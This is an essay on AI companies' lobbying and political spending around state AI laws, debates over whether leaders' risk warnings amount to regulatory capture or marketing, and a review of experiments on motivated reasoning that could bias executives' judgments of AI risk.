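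The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz presents itself as a defender of "Little Tech", and it opposed SB 1047. Most start-ups fall below the thresholds of laws like New York's RAISE Act, so an analyst who knew only that the firm invests in start-ups would have expected it not to oppose such laws. Its portfolio partly explains its opposition. The firm has also invested in xAI and the French developer Mistral, which train large models, and it profits most from the few start-ups that outgrow any threshold. It may also fear that a narrow rule will lead to a broad one, or dislike regulation on principle.

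**Small start-ups.** In 2024 more than a hundred start-ups signed a letter against SB 1047 organised by Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups. Few of them could have afforded to train a model that the bill covered, but many built products on model weights that Meta gave away, and they feared that the bill would stop those releases. Start-ups that buy access to closed models could gain from regulation of their suppliers, even if their investors are campaigning against AI rules. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell models to start-ups and also compete with them, and proposes a ban on unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service.

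### Money in elections

Campaign money is further evidence of what these groups want. American super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC favouring lighter rules, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its main donors included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It wants a single national framework in place of state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta had put about $65 million into its own political groups by February 2026, according to The New York Times. On the other side, Anthropic announced that month that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and has affiliated super PACs.

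These sums date from the start of the election year, and later donations will have changed the totals. At that point, the money against state rules was several times the money for them. If frontier developers as a group expected to profit from regulation, their spending went against their financial interest.

Brockman's donation shows that positions and interests can be hard to match even within one company. He gave personally, and OpenAI did not. A few months later, Altman asked the Security Council for common standards on testing and oversight. Those positions are compatible if OpenAI wants national or global standards and dislikes state laws, but someone who heard only Altman's speech would not have learned of the second preference.

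### Was September 2026 an attempt at capture?

Commentators on the left and right read the warnings as a bid for favourable rules. Timothy Carney, a conservative columnist, thought "capture" was too weak a word. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argued that big business doesn't need to capture regulations it has fathered and already has custody of, and called the result "regulatory robbery". From the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who believes all of the warnings could still share Noah's reluctance to let the companies write the rules.

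In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout wrote that the companies had requested immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and federal law that overrides state law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. This is the best version of the charge because it names benefits the companies could receive. As in the invented example, an agreement to slow down could save all the leading companies money, and competition law exists partly to stop rivals from making such agreements.

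The list fits some leaders better than others. Amodei did ask for government help where the law hinders agreements on pacing, but in 2025 he publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The antitrust request also has an innocent explanation. If the danger is real, and a company that slows down alone loses its customers to one that does not, then the companies have to coordinate. A sincere leader and a would-be cartel member would both ask for permission, but only the cartel member would have reason to resist conditions such as government supervision of the agreement, an expiry date or a ban on discussing prices.

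In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) made nearly the opposite complaint. He called Amodei's solutions "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own development. Weak rules would cost Anthropic little, but they would also do little to hurt its rivals. The proposals could be both toothless and crushing to competitors only if they were cheap for large companies and expensive for small ones. Outside evaluators with employee-like access might have that effect, depending on who pays for them, but speed limits on the most advanced models would not.

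The economist Alex Tabarrok denied that the capture model fits at all in his blog post *What regulatory capture actually looks like*. His co-blogger Tyler Cowen agreed with him about the standard model in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026). The airline case supports them. The Civil Aeronautics Board already had the power to shut out new airlines when existing ones benefited from its decisions, whereas in September 2026 no federal regulator had general power to decide who could build AI. Teachout's objection still holds, because an AI-only regulator would be a new body that the companies could later try to influence. But the objection is a forecast about an agency that does not exist, and a well-designed law could keep it from coming true.

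### Danger as marketing

Other critics think the warnings are meant for customers and investors. In this theory, which Scott Alexander described and rejected in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), the warnings advertise the product, because an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to help with office work. The title of The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* suggests a similar motive, though the article allows that Amodei may really believe his frightening stories. The article compares AI companies' regulatory proposals with the climate plans of oil companies, which made promises when they feared regulation, kept lobbying against laws they disliked and later abandoned most of the plans.

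*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists whether AI companies benefit from attention to existential risk as one of the questions people disagree about. Warnings about this risk could plausibly help companies recruit worried engineers or persuade investors that the technology is powerful. They could also frighten business customers, who would rather not buy a product that might attack other companies' systems. Stocks fell slightly on the Monday after Amodei's essay, which is evidence against the theory that such warnings are marketing, but it is weak evidence because it covers one day's prices and Anthropic's own shares were not yet on the market. A company can also show that its models are powerful by publishing test results, without saying that they could destroy humanity. Anyone who thinks the warnings are marketing therefore has to explain why leaders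 would choose the riskier way of making the same point.

In *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, Coulter (2026) assumed that AI companies benefit from alarm. Showing this would require evidence that the warnings brought the companies more sales, investment or favourable rules, and that these gains outweighed any harm the warnings did them.

### What the warnings have cost

Alexander answered all these theories by arguing that the plots would be "incredibly dumb". He also argued that independent experts are just as worried, and that leaders such as Amodei were worried before they had companies. Those two arguments need separate evidence, but his claim that the plots would be dumb can be checked against what happened to the companies that autumn.

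In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported that Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could force changes to the design of its models. The warnings can't be the only cause of the investigation. It began in the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face would have interested regulators even if Amodei and Altman had kept quiet.

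The link is more direct in the nonprofits' November lawsuit, which cites the leaders' own warnings. The halt it seeks would be far worse for a frontier developer than any compliance cost. The court may well refuse to order one, and then the warnings will have led only to legal fees and some embarrassment for the companies. The suit also names three competitors of Anthropic and OpenAI, so those two would not be the only companies affected.

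The harm from the anger in Washington is harder to estimate, since Trump signed an accord with the companies within weeks of calling the danger a hoax. Anthropic's warnings may have done it more harm earlier. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* argued that they had encouraged government control over new models, which could leave the most advanced ones available only to insiders and favoured companies. Anthropic might be one of those companies, but it would lose most of the customers for its best product.

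These costs are evidence against a deliberate plot only if the leaders could have foreseen them, because people do attempt foolish plots. Amodei could have foreseen hostility. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast that, according to people he trusted, Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Baker's story is hearsay, but Sacks responded by repeating his charge of regulatory capture. A month later Amodei published a warning that was bound to provoke the same accusation from people close to the president. That makes a cynical calculation less likely, but still possible, since he may have expected the gains from favourable rules to be larger.

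### Sincere rivals

Drawing on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose, Cowen offered an explanation that doesn't require a conspiracy. He wrote that Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe that the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI and that the world will be best served if their own company wins. In his view, they already have plenty of money, so they want the ability to achieve large ends before anyone else does. He thought they really were worried about safety, but more worried about losing the race.

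Cowen's theory predicts different choices than a profit motive would. A leader who mainly wants money should accept a rule that enriches his company but lets a rival take the lead, and should reject one that costs a great deal but keeps his company in front. Under Cowen's theory, he would do the opposite. Amodei's support for expensive speed limits fits the theory if the limits would preserve Anthropic's lead, and counts against it if they would let OpenAI catch up. Cowen suggested watching spending on computing power, which was still rising amid the talk of a pause.

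Cowen concluded that people should believe these leaders when they say their motives are altruistic, which is too generous if it means believing that they are right. If three men each think that the world needs his own company to win, at least two of them are mistaken, and each has reached the conclusion that gives him the most power. Selection could explain this, since people who trust nobody else with a technology are more likely to start a company to build it. Motivated reasoning could also explain it, if running the company made each man surer that he was the right person for the job. Alexander's argument about foolish plots does not count against motivated reasoning, because a person can talk himself into a belief without planning to profit from it.

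## How a business interest can change a sincere belief

A business interest usually changes a sincere belief through a series of small choices that can each seem reasonable at the time. A chief executive who wants a model to be safe decides which tests to order, how hard to question the results, what to say about them in public and whose advice to take. Later, she remembers some results better than others. Psychologists and economists have tested each of these steps, mostly in experiments with students and small sums of money. Some effects have appeared in many experiments, but one of the largest and most careful studies found none.

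### What people look up

A simple way to keep a comfortable belief is to avoid finding out whether it is true. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang let students choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In one version, students knew that taking $6 would leave another student with $1, while taking $5 would leave that student with $5. About three-quarters took the $5. In another version, they did not know which choice was better for the other student but could find out for free by clicking a button. Nearly half did not click, and most of those took the $6.

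This result has held up. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) pooled similar experiments with more than 6,000 participants and found that about 40% chose not to know. Technology companies face a similar choice when they decide whether to test a model for a dangerous ability, because if they don't run the test, they won't have to explain a bad result.

People may also avoid bad news by choosing a slanted source, but the evidence for this is weaker. In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) report a preregistered experiment with 4,000 American adults. Some participants could keep a $20 donation meant to fight climate change. Others could only divide $20 between two climate charities. If people excuse selfish acts by playing down the harm, those who could keep the money should have been more likely to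 choose a video that disputed climate science, but 49.7% of them chose it, compared with 51.5% of the others.

Stoetzer and Zimmermann also tested beliefs directly. They asked other participants to guess how many out of 100 climate scientists doubt that humans are the main cause of global warming, and paid them for accuracy. Participants who could take the donation guessed 33 on average, compared with 36 for those who could not. The difference is small and may be chance, and the prediction was that those who could take the donation would guess higher. Participants did have a motive, since about 41% of those who could take the donation did so.

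This is good evidence that a small, one-off stake does not change a belief people have held for years, though the margin of error allows for a shift of less than one percentage point in the predicted direction. The result is weaker evidence about a stake that lasts a whole career. IZA, the Bonn research institute where both economists work, reported some sign in the same data that denying climate change is part of some people's political identity. The experimenters did not vary that motive, and people give up $20 more easily than part of their identity.

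### How hard people question it

Once people have a result, they can still decide whether to accept it. Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed this with a fake medical test in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). They told students that the test would detect an enzyme deficiency. Each student put saliva on a strip of paper and waited for it to turn green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency and others believed it meant they did not, according to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour.

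When an unchanged strip meant bad news, students waited about 30 seconds longer before accepting the result than when it meant good news. About half of the students with bad news tested themselves again, compared with about a fifth of those with good news.

Checking a surprising result is sensible, and healthy students had reason to be surprised by a deficiency. But even sensible checks produce a bias if people apply them only to unwelcome results. Suppose a safety test wrongly passes a dangerous model 10% of the time. If a company repeats a failed test up to twice and stops as soon as the model passes, the chance of clearing the dangerous model rises from 10% to 27% (1 − 0.9³, if the errors are independent). This can happen even when the engineers run every test honestly, and each repetition may have a good technical reason.

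People can also read the same evidence differently. In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of students 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately guessed what a judge had awarded and said what settlement would be fair. A close guess earned a bonus. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and delay cost both students money.

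Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes the 1995 version, in which half the pairs learned their roles before they read the file and half learned them afterwards. An unbiased reader would make the same guess in either order. Among pairs who knew their roles first, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $18,500 more than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their roles after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got results largely in line with the original.

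The bias seems to come mainly from neglecting evidence for the other side. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) ran the same case with 98 business students and asked half the pairs to list their own side's weaknesses before negotiating. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676 in pairs asked to make the list, compared with $21,783 in the other pairs. The share of pairs that failed to settle was 4%, compared with 35%. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had not helped. Those people expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think that they were immune.

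The more complicated a case is, the more facts people can choose from to support the view that suits them. In Thompson and Loewenstein's *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (1992), background information about a labour dispute made negotiators' ideas of fairness more self-serving, and larger biases predicted longer strikes. More information therefore does not necessarily bring two sides closer to agreement. A risk report hundreds of pages long may contain plenty of support for both a worried executive's view and a relaxed one's.

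### What people remember

Bad news can change people's beliefs about themselves at first and then lose its effect. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020), Florian Zimmermann gave students an intelligence test and told them how they compared with a few randomly chosen members of their group, so students with the same score could get different news. A month later, good news still affected students' views of themselves, but the effect of bad news had largely disappeared. Students who got bad news were also worse at recalling it, though this difference shrank when Zimmermann offered a large reward for accuracy.

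In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (2022), Huffman, Raymond and Shvets found a similar pattern among store managers who competed repeatedly for bonuses based on their rank against one another and learned their results each time. The researchers asked the managers to predict which fifth of the ranking they would reach next and to recall which fifth they had reached before, and paid them for accuracy. On average, the managers predicted and remembered higher ranks than they achieved. Those with the most flattering memories also tended to make the most overconfident predictions.

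The managers' study cannot show that flattering memories caused the overconfidence, because a manager who was already sure of his ability might fill in a forgotten result with a good one. Zimmermann avoided that problem by using random feedback, but his participants were students. Together the two studies make it plausible that a leader who has lived through several false alarms and near misses will remember the false alarms better if he wants to keep building, or the near misses better if he has staked his reputation on a warning.

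### What people argue for

Self-persuasion means coming to believe a position by arguing for it, as Little and Nunnari's participants seem to have done with ballot propositions.

In Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), people read the same information about a fictional company that was for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played their auditors. The auditors first gave a public valuation, then a private one with a reward for coming close to impartial experts' judgment. Even their private valuations favoured their clients. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002), an earlier account, put the difference between the two groups of auditors at 30%.

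The private valuations are important because someone who was misstating the value on purpose would have stopped when paid to be accurate. Moore and colleagues suggest that arguments a person makes in one role come to mind more easily in the next. An auditor who has told a client why its business will succeed will think of those reasons again when she has to judge whether it can survive. A chief executive who tells investors in the morning that safety problems are solvable may think of the same reasons in the afternoon when he decides whether to release a model.

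Competitive debaters are a harder test, because they are used to arguing for views they do not hold. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international competitions in which organisers randomly assigned each team a side. The debaters' factual beliefs moved towards their assigned side, and they became more confident that their side was the better one. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments. Raising the reward for accurate beliefs tenfold did not remove them.

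People may begin to persuade themselves before they try to persuade anyone else. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave participants an intelligence test and told some of them that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Those participants became more confident than the rest, although they had no more reason to be. Extra confidence also made people more convincing. Founders who need to raise money are in a similar position, and investors may prefer the ones who have already convinced themselves.

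The classic explanation for self-persuasion did badly in a large replication. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of freely doing something that conflicts with them. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Some wrote an essay against their own view after the researchers stressed that they were free to refuse, and others wrote one without much choice. The theory predicts more change in the people who felt free, but the two groups ended up with similar attitudes. *When replication fails* (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) has since discussed several possible reasons for the failure.

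Both groups still ended up closer to the essay's position than people who had written about something neutral. So the replication weakens one theory of why arguing for a position changes people's minds, but supports the claim that it does. If choice makes little difference, a lobbyist told what to argue could persuade himself as easily as a founder who chose the message.

### Disliking the remedy

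Leaders can also come to doubt a risk because the policy proposed to address it would hurt their business. This is a form of solution aversion, which means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, introduced the idea to explain why American Republicans doubted climate science more than Democrats did. They thought that many Republicans objected mainly to the usual solution, which was more government regulation. Earlier explanations had focused on how people feel about the problem itself.

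The first of the four studies in their paper was correlational, and it linked part of the gap between the parties to their views of the remedies.

In the second, an experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then evaluated a policy. Some were given a carbon tax or another form of regulation, and others a policy that relied on the free market, for example through green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those given regulation thought temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55% of those given the free-market policy. The type of policy made no difference among Democrats. A 2014 column in Bangor Daily News, *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science*, gave 17% and 64% for the same experiment, but those figures are for agreement with the UN's climate panel, not for the temperature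 estimate.

In the third study, which was about the harm air pollution does to people's lungs, Republicans were again more sceptical when the remedy conflicted with their values.

The fourth study tested the other side of politics, using violent home break-ins as the problem. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws than when it was tighter ones. This matters for AI because it shows that solution aversion is not limited to people who dislike regulation.

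The experiments were small, with between 120 and 188 participants each, according to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*. If participants were split evenly by party and remedy, each percentage for Republicans is based on fewer than 50 people. With 40 people in each group, the 33-point difference would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the true effect could be much smaller than newspapers reported.

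It is also unclear how much of the effect is motivated. A Republican who reads about a carbon tax may take the tax as a clue that the statement comes from political opponents, and so trust the statement less. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy among Republicans, Democrats and independents. They pointed out that dislike of the policies could reduce belief, as Campbell and Kay suggest, but doubt about the science could equally reduce support for them.

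If solution aversion applies to AI, a founder who thinks the remedy for the danger is a licensing agency should doubt the danger more than one who thinks the remedy is better security software. A critic could check this. Someone who wants AI to slow down might similarly doubt reports that China is catching up, because the usual remedy is to go faster.

### The economics of chosen belief

Economists have modelled these effects by treating a belief as something people partly choose. George Akerlof and William Dickens began this work with *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). They assumed that people care what they believe and can influence their beliefs by choosing their sources of information, and that beliefs last once formed.

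Their main example is a dangerous factory. Thinking about the danger every day is frightening, so some workers come to believe that the job is safe. Later somebody invents a cheap safety device. Workers who saw the danger clearly would buy it, but those who have persuaded themselves that the job is safe do not think they need it. A law requiring the device can then make even those workers better off. People at AI companies who have convinced themselves that a danger isn't real would similarly see little reason to pay for protection against it.

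Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole asked how a person can fool herself if she knows that she tends to do so. *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002) describes a person who can, with some effort, push bad news out of mind because confidence will help her persist with a hard task. Later she remembers only the good news, but she knows that she tends to forget bad news, so she discounts what she remembers. This limits how far she can deceive herself, but self-deception can still work. In *Mindful Economics* (2016), they distinguished between valuing a belief because it feels good and valuing it because it is useful, for example for motivating oneself or convincing others.

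A simple version shows what such models predict. Let d be the number of percentage points by which a leader underestimates a danger. Each point gives her a benefit b, such as peace of mind or an easier time with investors. The distortion also has a cost, k times d squared. The cost grows faster than the distortion because a large error leads to worse decisions than a small one and needs stranger excuses. Her net gain is

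bd − kd²

which is greatest when one more point brings as much benefit as cost, so that b = 2kd, or

d = b/2k

With b = 2 and k = 0.1, the belief shifts by 10 points. If an unbiased reading of the evidence puts the chance of a serious accident at 30%, she will believe it is 20%. No leader does this calculation consciously, but many small choices about what to read and what to question might lead her to the same belief.

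The penalty k has at least two parts. One is the effort of explaining away the evidence, which is small when the evidence is vague. The other is the share of the harm from a wrong belief that she feels. Suppose the effort contributes 0.02 to k and the harm contributes 0.08 if she bears all of it, which gives the original 0.1. If three-quarters of the harm falls on outsiders and she gives that share no weight, the harm contributes only 0.02 and k drops to 0.04. The shift in her belief then grows from 10 points to 25.

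The value of b is negative when a leader benefits from fear of AI, perhaps because she has built a reputation on warnings or wants rules that will hurt rivals. By the same formula, she will then overestimate the danger.

| Leader's situation | b | k | Belief, if an unbiased estimate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from reassurance and bears all the harm of an error | 2 | 0.1 | 20% |
| Gains from reassurance and bears a quarter of the harm | 2 | 0.04 | 5% |
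| Gains from alarm and bears all the harm of an error | −2 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Gains from alarm and bears a quarter of the harm | −2 | 0.04 | 55% |

Too much alarm can also harm outsiders. If excessive caution delays a medicine, most of the harm falls on the patients who needed it.

Human extinction would kill a company leader along with everyone else, but how much reason this gives her to judge the risk accurately depends on what she thinks her own mistake would change. If she thinks her rivals will build the same system whatever she does, an accurate belief would hardly improve her chance of survival, and she might lose her company because of it. A leader who thinks she could stop the race on her own has a much stronger reason to get the answer right.

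Experiments support some of this. Engelmann, Lebreton, Salem-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, asked 1,714 people across five experiments to identify visual patterns, some of which could mean an electric shock or a loss of money. People were worse at recognising these patterns than the others. The bias was larger when the patterns were less clear, which fits the idea that vague evidence is easier to explain away. Larger rewards for accuracy helped only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer.

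However, the bias disappeared when the patterns meant a possible gain instead of a loss. If that carries over to business, a founder who fears losing her company may be more prone to wishful thinking than one who only hopes to get richer. The result also suggests that fear of AI could itself lead people to underestimate the danger, whether or not they own shares. The climate experiment by Stoetzer and Zimmermann is also hard to reconcile with the model. The harm in that experiment fell almost entirely on outsiders, so k should have been low, but beliefs did not move as predicted. The payment for accuracy would have raised k somewhat, but anyone defending the model has to explain why that increase was enough to prevent the predicted change.

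### From one person to a company

A leader's colleagues could correct her mistakes, but they often have the same business interest. Oprea and Yuksel (2022), in *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs*, had people estimate how well they had done on an intelligence test, then showed them the estimate of someone with a similar score. This information could have made their estimates more accurate, but their estimates became much more biased. People gave too much weight to a partner's estimate when it implied good news about themselves.

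Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) sets out when denial will spread through an organisation. Several people work on a shared project, and each decides how much effort to put in. Leaving aside the cost of that effort, person i eventually receives

θ[αeᵢ + (1 − α)e₋ᵢ]

where eᵢ is her own effort and e₋ᵢ is the average effort of the others. The number α measures how much her fate depends on her own actions as opposed to theirs, and θ is the project's return. Everyone gets the same news about θ. People dread bad outcomes in advance, so when the news is bad, each of them may be tempted to ignore it.

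The outcome depends on whether θ is negative in the bad case, meaning that further work on the project does harm. If it is, colleagues who ignore the bad news and carry on will increase everyone's losses. Suppose an executive expects to lose 10 if her colleagues face the facts and 40 if they do not. Their denial makes the truth four times as painful for her, so she has more reason to join them in it. Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion".

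If a project is disappointing but further work still does some good, colleagues who carry on reduce a person's losses. This makes the truth easier to face and limits the spread of denial. It implies that harmful delusions spread more easily than useful ones. Denial also tends to spread from managers to employees, because employees' fates depend more on their managers' decisions than the other way round.

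A race to build dangerous AI would meet the condition. If the technology is as risky as Amodei fears, each developer that carries on anyway makes the future worse for everyone else, including staff who have noticed the danger but cannot stop it. If the technology is safe, the condition does not hold and there is no danger to deny. The model also does not explain how exaggerated alarm could spread, because it relies on people wanting to avoid dread. People at an alarmed company would need some other reward for their beliefs, such as a sense of importance or colleagues' approval.

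In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked at the homes that 400 managers in securitisation, the business of turning mortgages into investments, bought and sold during the American housing bubble. Managers who expected a crash should have sold their houses or at least avoided buying more. The group did no better at this than lawyers or stock analysts who worked outside the housing market, and some bought larger or second homes. Most seem to have sincerely believed in what their industry was selling. Denial could explain that, but so could selection, since people who were optimistic about housing would have been more likely to take the jobs.

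Hiring and departures can also give a company a shared view of AI risk, whether relaxed or worried, even if no one changes their mind. Interviewers may think that applicants who agree with them have better judgment, and each dissenter who leaves makes the remaining ones more isolated. A leader may then count her colleagues' agreement as independent support for her view, even though she chose many of them partly because they agreed with her.

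Information also changes as it moves up through a company. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser asked students to pass on a telephone message. The students were more likely to pass on the full content when the news was good than when it was bad. Even a modest reluctance adds up across the layers of a large company. Suppose engineers write 50 reassuring reports and 50 worrying ones, and each of three layers of management passes on 95% of the reassuring reports but only 70% of the worrying ones. About 43 reassuring reports and 17 worrying ones reach the chief executive. Half of the original reports were worrying, but only 29% of the ones she receives are, so she could read them all fairly and still be too optimistic.

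In a company that rewards people for finding dangers, the percentages could be the other way round, and she would be too pessimistic.

### From students to chief executives

Most of these experiments did not test people like Jensen Huang or Dario Amodei. Single experiments also call for caution: when a large team that included Zwaan, Nosek and Errington repeated studies from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, the results held up for only about half of the papers. The bargaining experiment and the experiments on wilful ignorance have been replicated, but there is less evidence for solution aversion. The size of the belief change in any of these studies is a poor guide to how much a chief executive's beliefs would change.

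Professional experience does not seem to remove the bias. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described a study in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. The auditors were about 30% more likely to say that the accounts followed the rules if they imagined that the company had hired them than if they imagined working for an outside investor. According to research summarised by Stark and Milyavsky, lawyers and law students also tend to judge a case in favour of the side they represent. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) reports experiments in which people who played a prosecutor or a defence lawyer made biased judgments even when they had strong reasons to be accurate, mainly because they played down the evidence against their side.

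Real negotiators show a similar pattern. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviewed a survey of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers wrote to the heads of both sides to ask which nearby districts were comparable, and the unions tended to name better-paid ones, according to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*. This is weaker evidence than the laboratory studies because a union leader might choose such districts as a tactic. Autor lists this possibility among the study's limitations, and also notes that the study was not an experiment.

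There is less evidence about senior executives, and most of it concerns overconfidence in general. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked the chief financial officers of American companies for ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. The actual return fell inside those ranges only 36% of the time. This shows that senior executives can be much too confident about a subject they know well, but not that a stake in the answer made them so, because most of them had no particular reason to want a narrow range.

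Some differences between executives and students should make executives less biased. Executives have more to lose from a bad decision, and they can pay lawyers and analysts to challenge them. Babcock and colleagues found that listing the weaknesses of one's own case removed most of the bias, and a company can require this before every model release. Other differences should make executives more biased. A student argues for an assigned side for an hour, while a chief executive may argue for the same company for ten years, with most of his wealth and reputation depending on it and with colleagues who agree with him.

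Leaders get almost no feedback about catastrophic risk, and this may matter more than any of this. If one leader puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and another puts it at 0.1%, the first expects a year without one with 95% probability and the second with 99.9%. Such a year does little to show which estimate is better, so both leaders can go on believing what suits them.

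## Testing whether founders oppose rules out of self-interest

A founder who opposes a new AI rule may have come to dislike it while defending her company, as the experiments on self-persuasion suggest. But she may also have disliked government rules since she was a student, before she had a company to protect. In that case her view comes from a predisposition, a lasting general attitude, such as trust in markets, that shapes views on many questions. Researchers can look for predispositions by asking founders about rules for other industries. If founders care only about their own profits, they should object to those rules no more than anyone else does.

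### Higher taxes but fewer rules

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) surveyed American technology founders for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. They drew names at random from Crunchbase, a database of people in the technology industry, and tried to survey 4,245 founders and chief executives in the last week of February 2017. 691 replied, and the analysis covers the 603 who were American citizens or residents. Most were millionaires. For comparison, the researchers surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public in the same week.

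The founders were well to the left on most subjects. About 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9% had supported Donald Trump. Some 82% supported universal health care even if it meant higher taxes, and 83% wanted higher taxes on people who make more than $1 million a year. Regulation was the exception, as 82% said the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors. Founders scored within 0.05 points of Republican donors on an index of views about regulation that ran from 0 to 1.

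The researchers asked all respondents to choose among four statements about regulation and redistribution. About 60% of founders chose the one saying the government should tax the wealthy to fund social programmes but should not tightly regulate business, compared with 35% of Democratic donors, 21% of Republican donors and 30% of the millionaires among the public.

Most of these founders did not oppose taxes on the rich, contrary to what a simple theory of self-interest predicts. The theory could still hold if founders are "opportunistically liberal" and oppose only the policies that hurt their companies most directly. In Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, Ferenstein allowed that this could be true, but thought it less likely because dozens of founders had explained their politics to him as a coherent philosophy. His reason is weak, because on Kunda's account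 a founder with a self-serving view would probably have a philosophy to justify it.

### Florists, banks and drones

The experiments are better evidence. In one, the researchers asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93% thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. Among the public, most Democrats and most Republicans thought the florists' pricing was unfair.

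Founders therefore weren't just defending a technology company. But because 96% of founders sided with the florists, support for Uber could have been at most four points higher than support for the florists, so the experiment could hardly have detected a smaller effect of self-interest.

In another experiment, Broockman and colleagues asked people how far they agreed that "government regulation of business does more harm than good", on a scale from 1 to 4. For some people, they replaced "business" with "the technology industry". This raised agreement by 0.28 points among founders, 0.46 among Democratic donors and 0.19 among Democratic members of the public. Since most donors had no technology company to protect, the researchers concluded that founders were not answering differently just to protect their industry.

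The full results are a little less favourable to founders. When the question named banks and the financial industry, founders' agreement that regulation is harmful fell by 0.50 points, so they rated regulation of technology 0.78 points more harmful than regulation of finance. The difference was also 0.78 among Democratic donors, but only 0.39 among the Democratic public. Founders were no more protective of technology than Democratic donors were, but they may have been more protective than the Democratic public. The samples were too small to be sure. Within the margin of error, founders' reaction to the words "the technology industry" could have been anywhere from somewhat weaker than the Democratic public's to about 0.36 points stronger.

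The researchers also asked whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease in six industries, three of them in technology. The table shows average opposition to regulation, where 0 means everyone wanted more and 1 means everyone wanted less.

| Group | Finance, health insurance, oil and gas | Drones, self-driving cars, internet data |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic donors and public | 0.200 | 0.253 |
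| Founders | 0.283 | 0.348 |

Founders opposed regulation more than Democrats did, by 0.083 points for other industries and 0.095 points for technology. Their extra opposition to regulating their own sector was 0.012 points, which is not statistically significant. Even at the top of the margin of error, about 0.043 points, it would be only half the size of the gap for other industries. Broockman and colleagues had not planned this test, and added it after a peer reviewer's comment.

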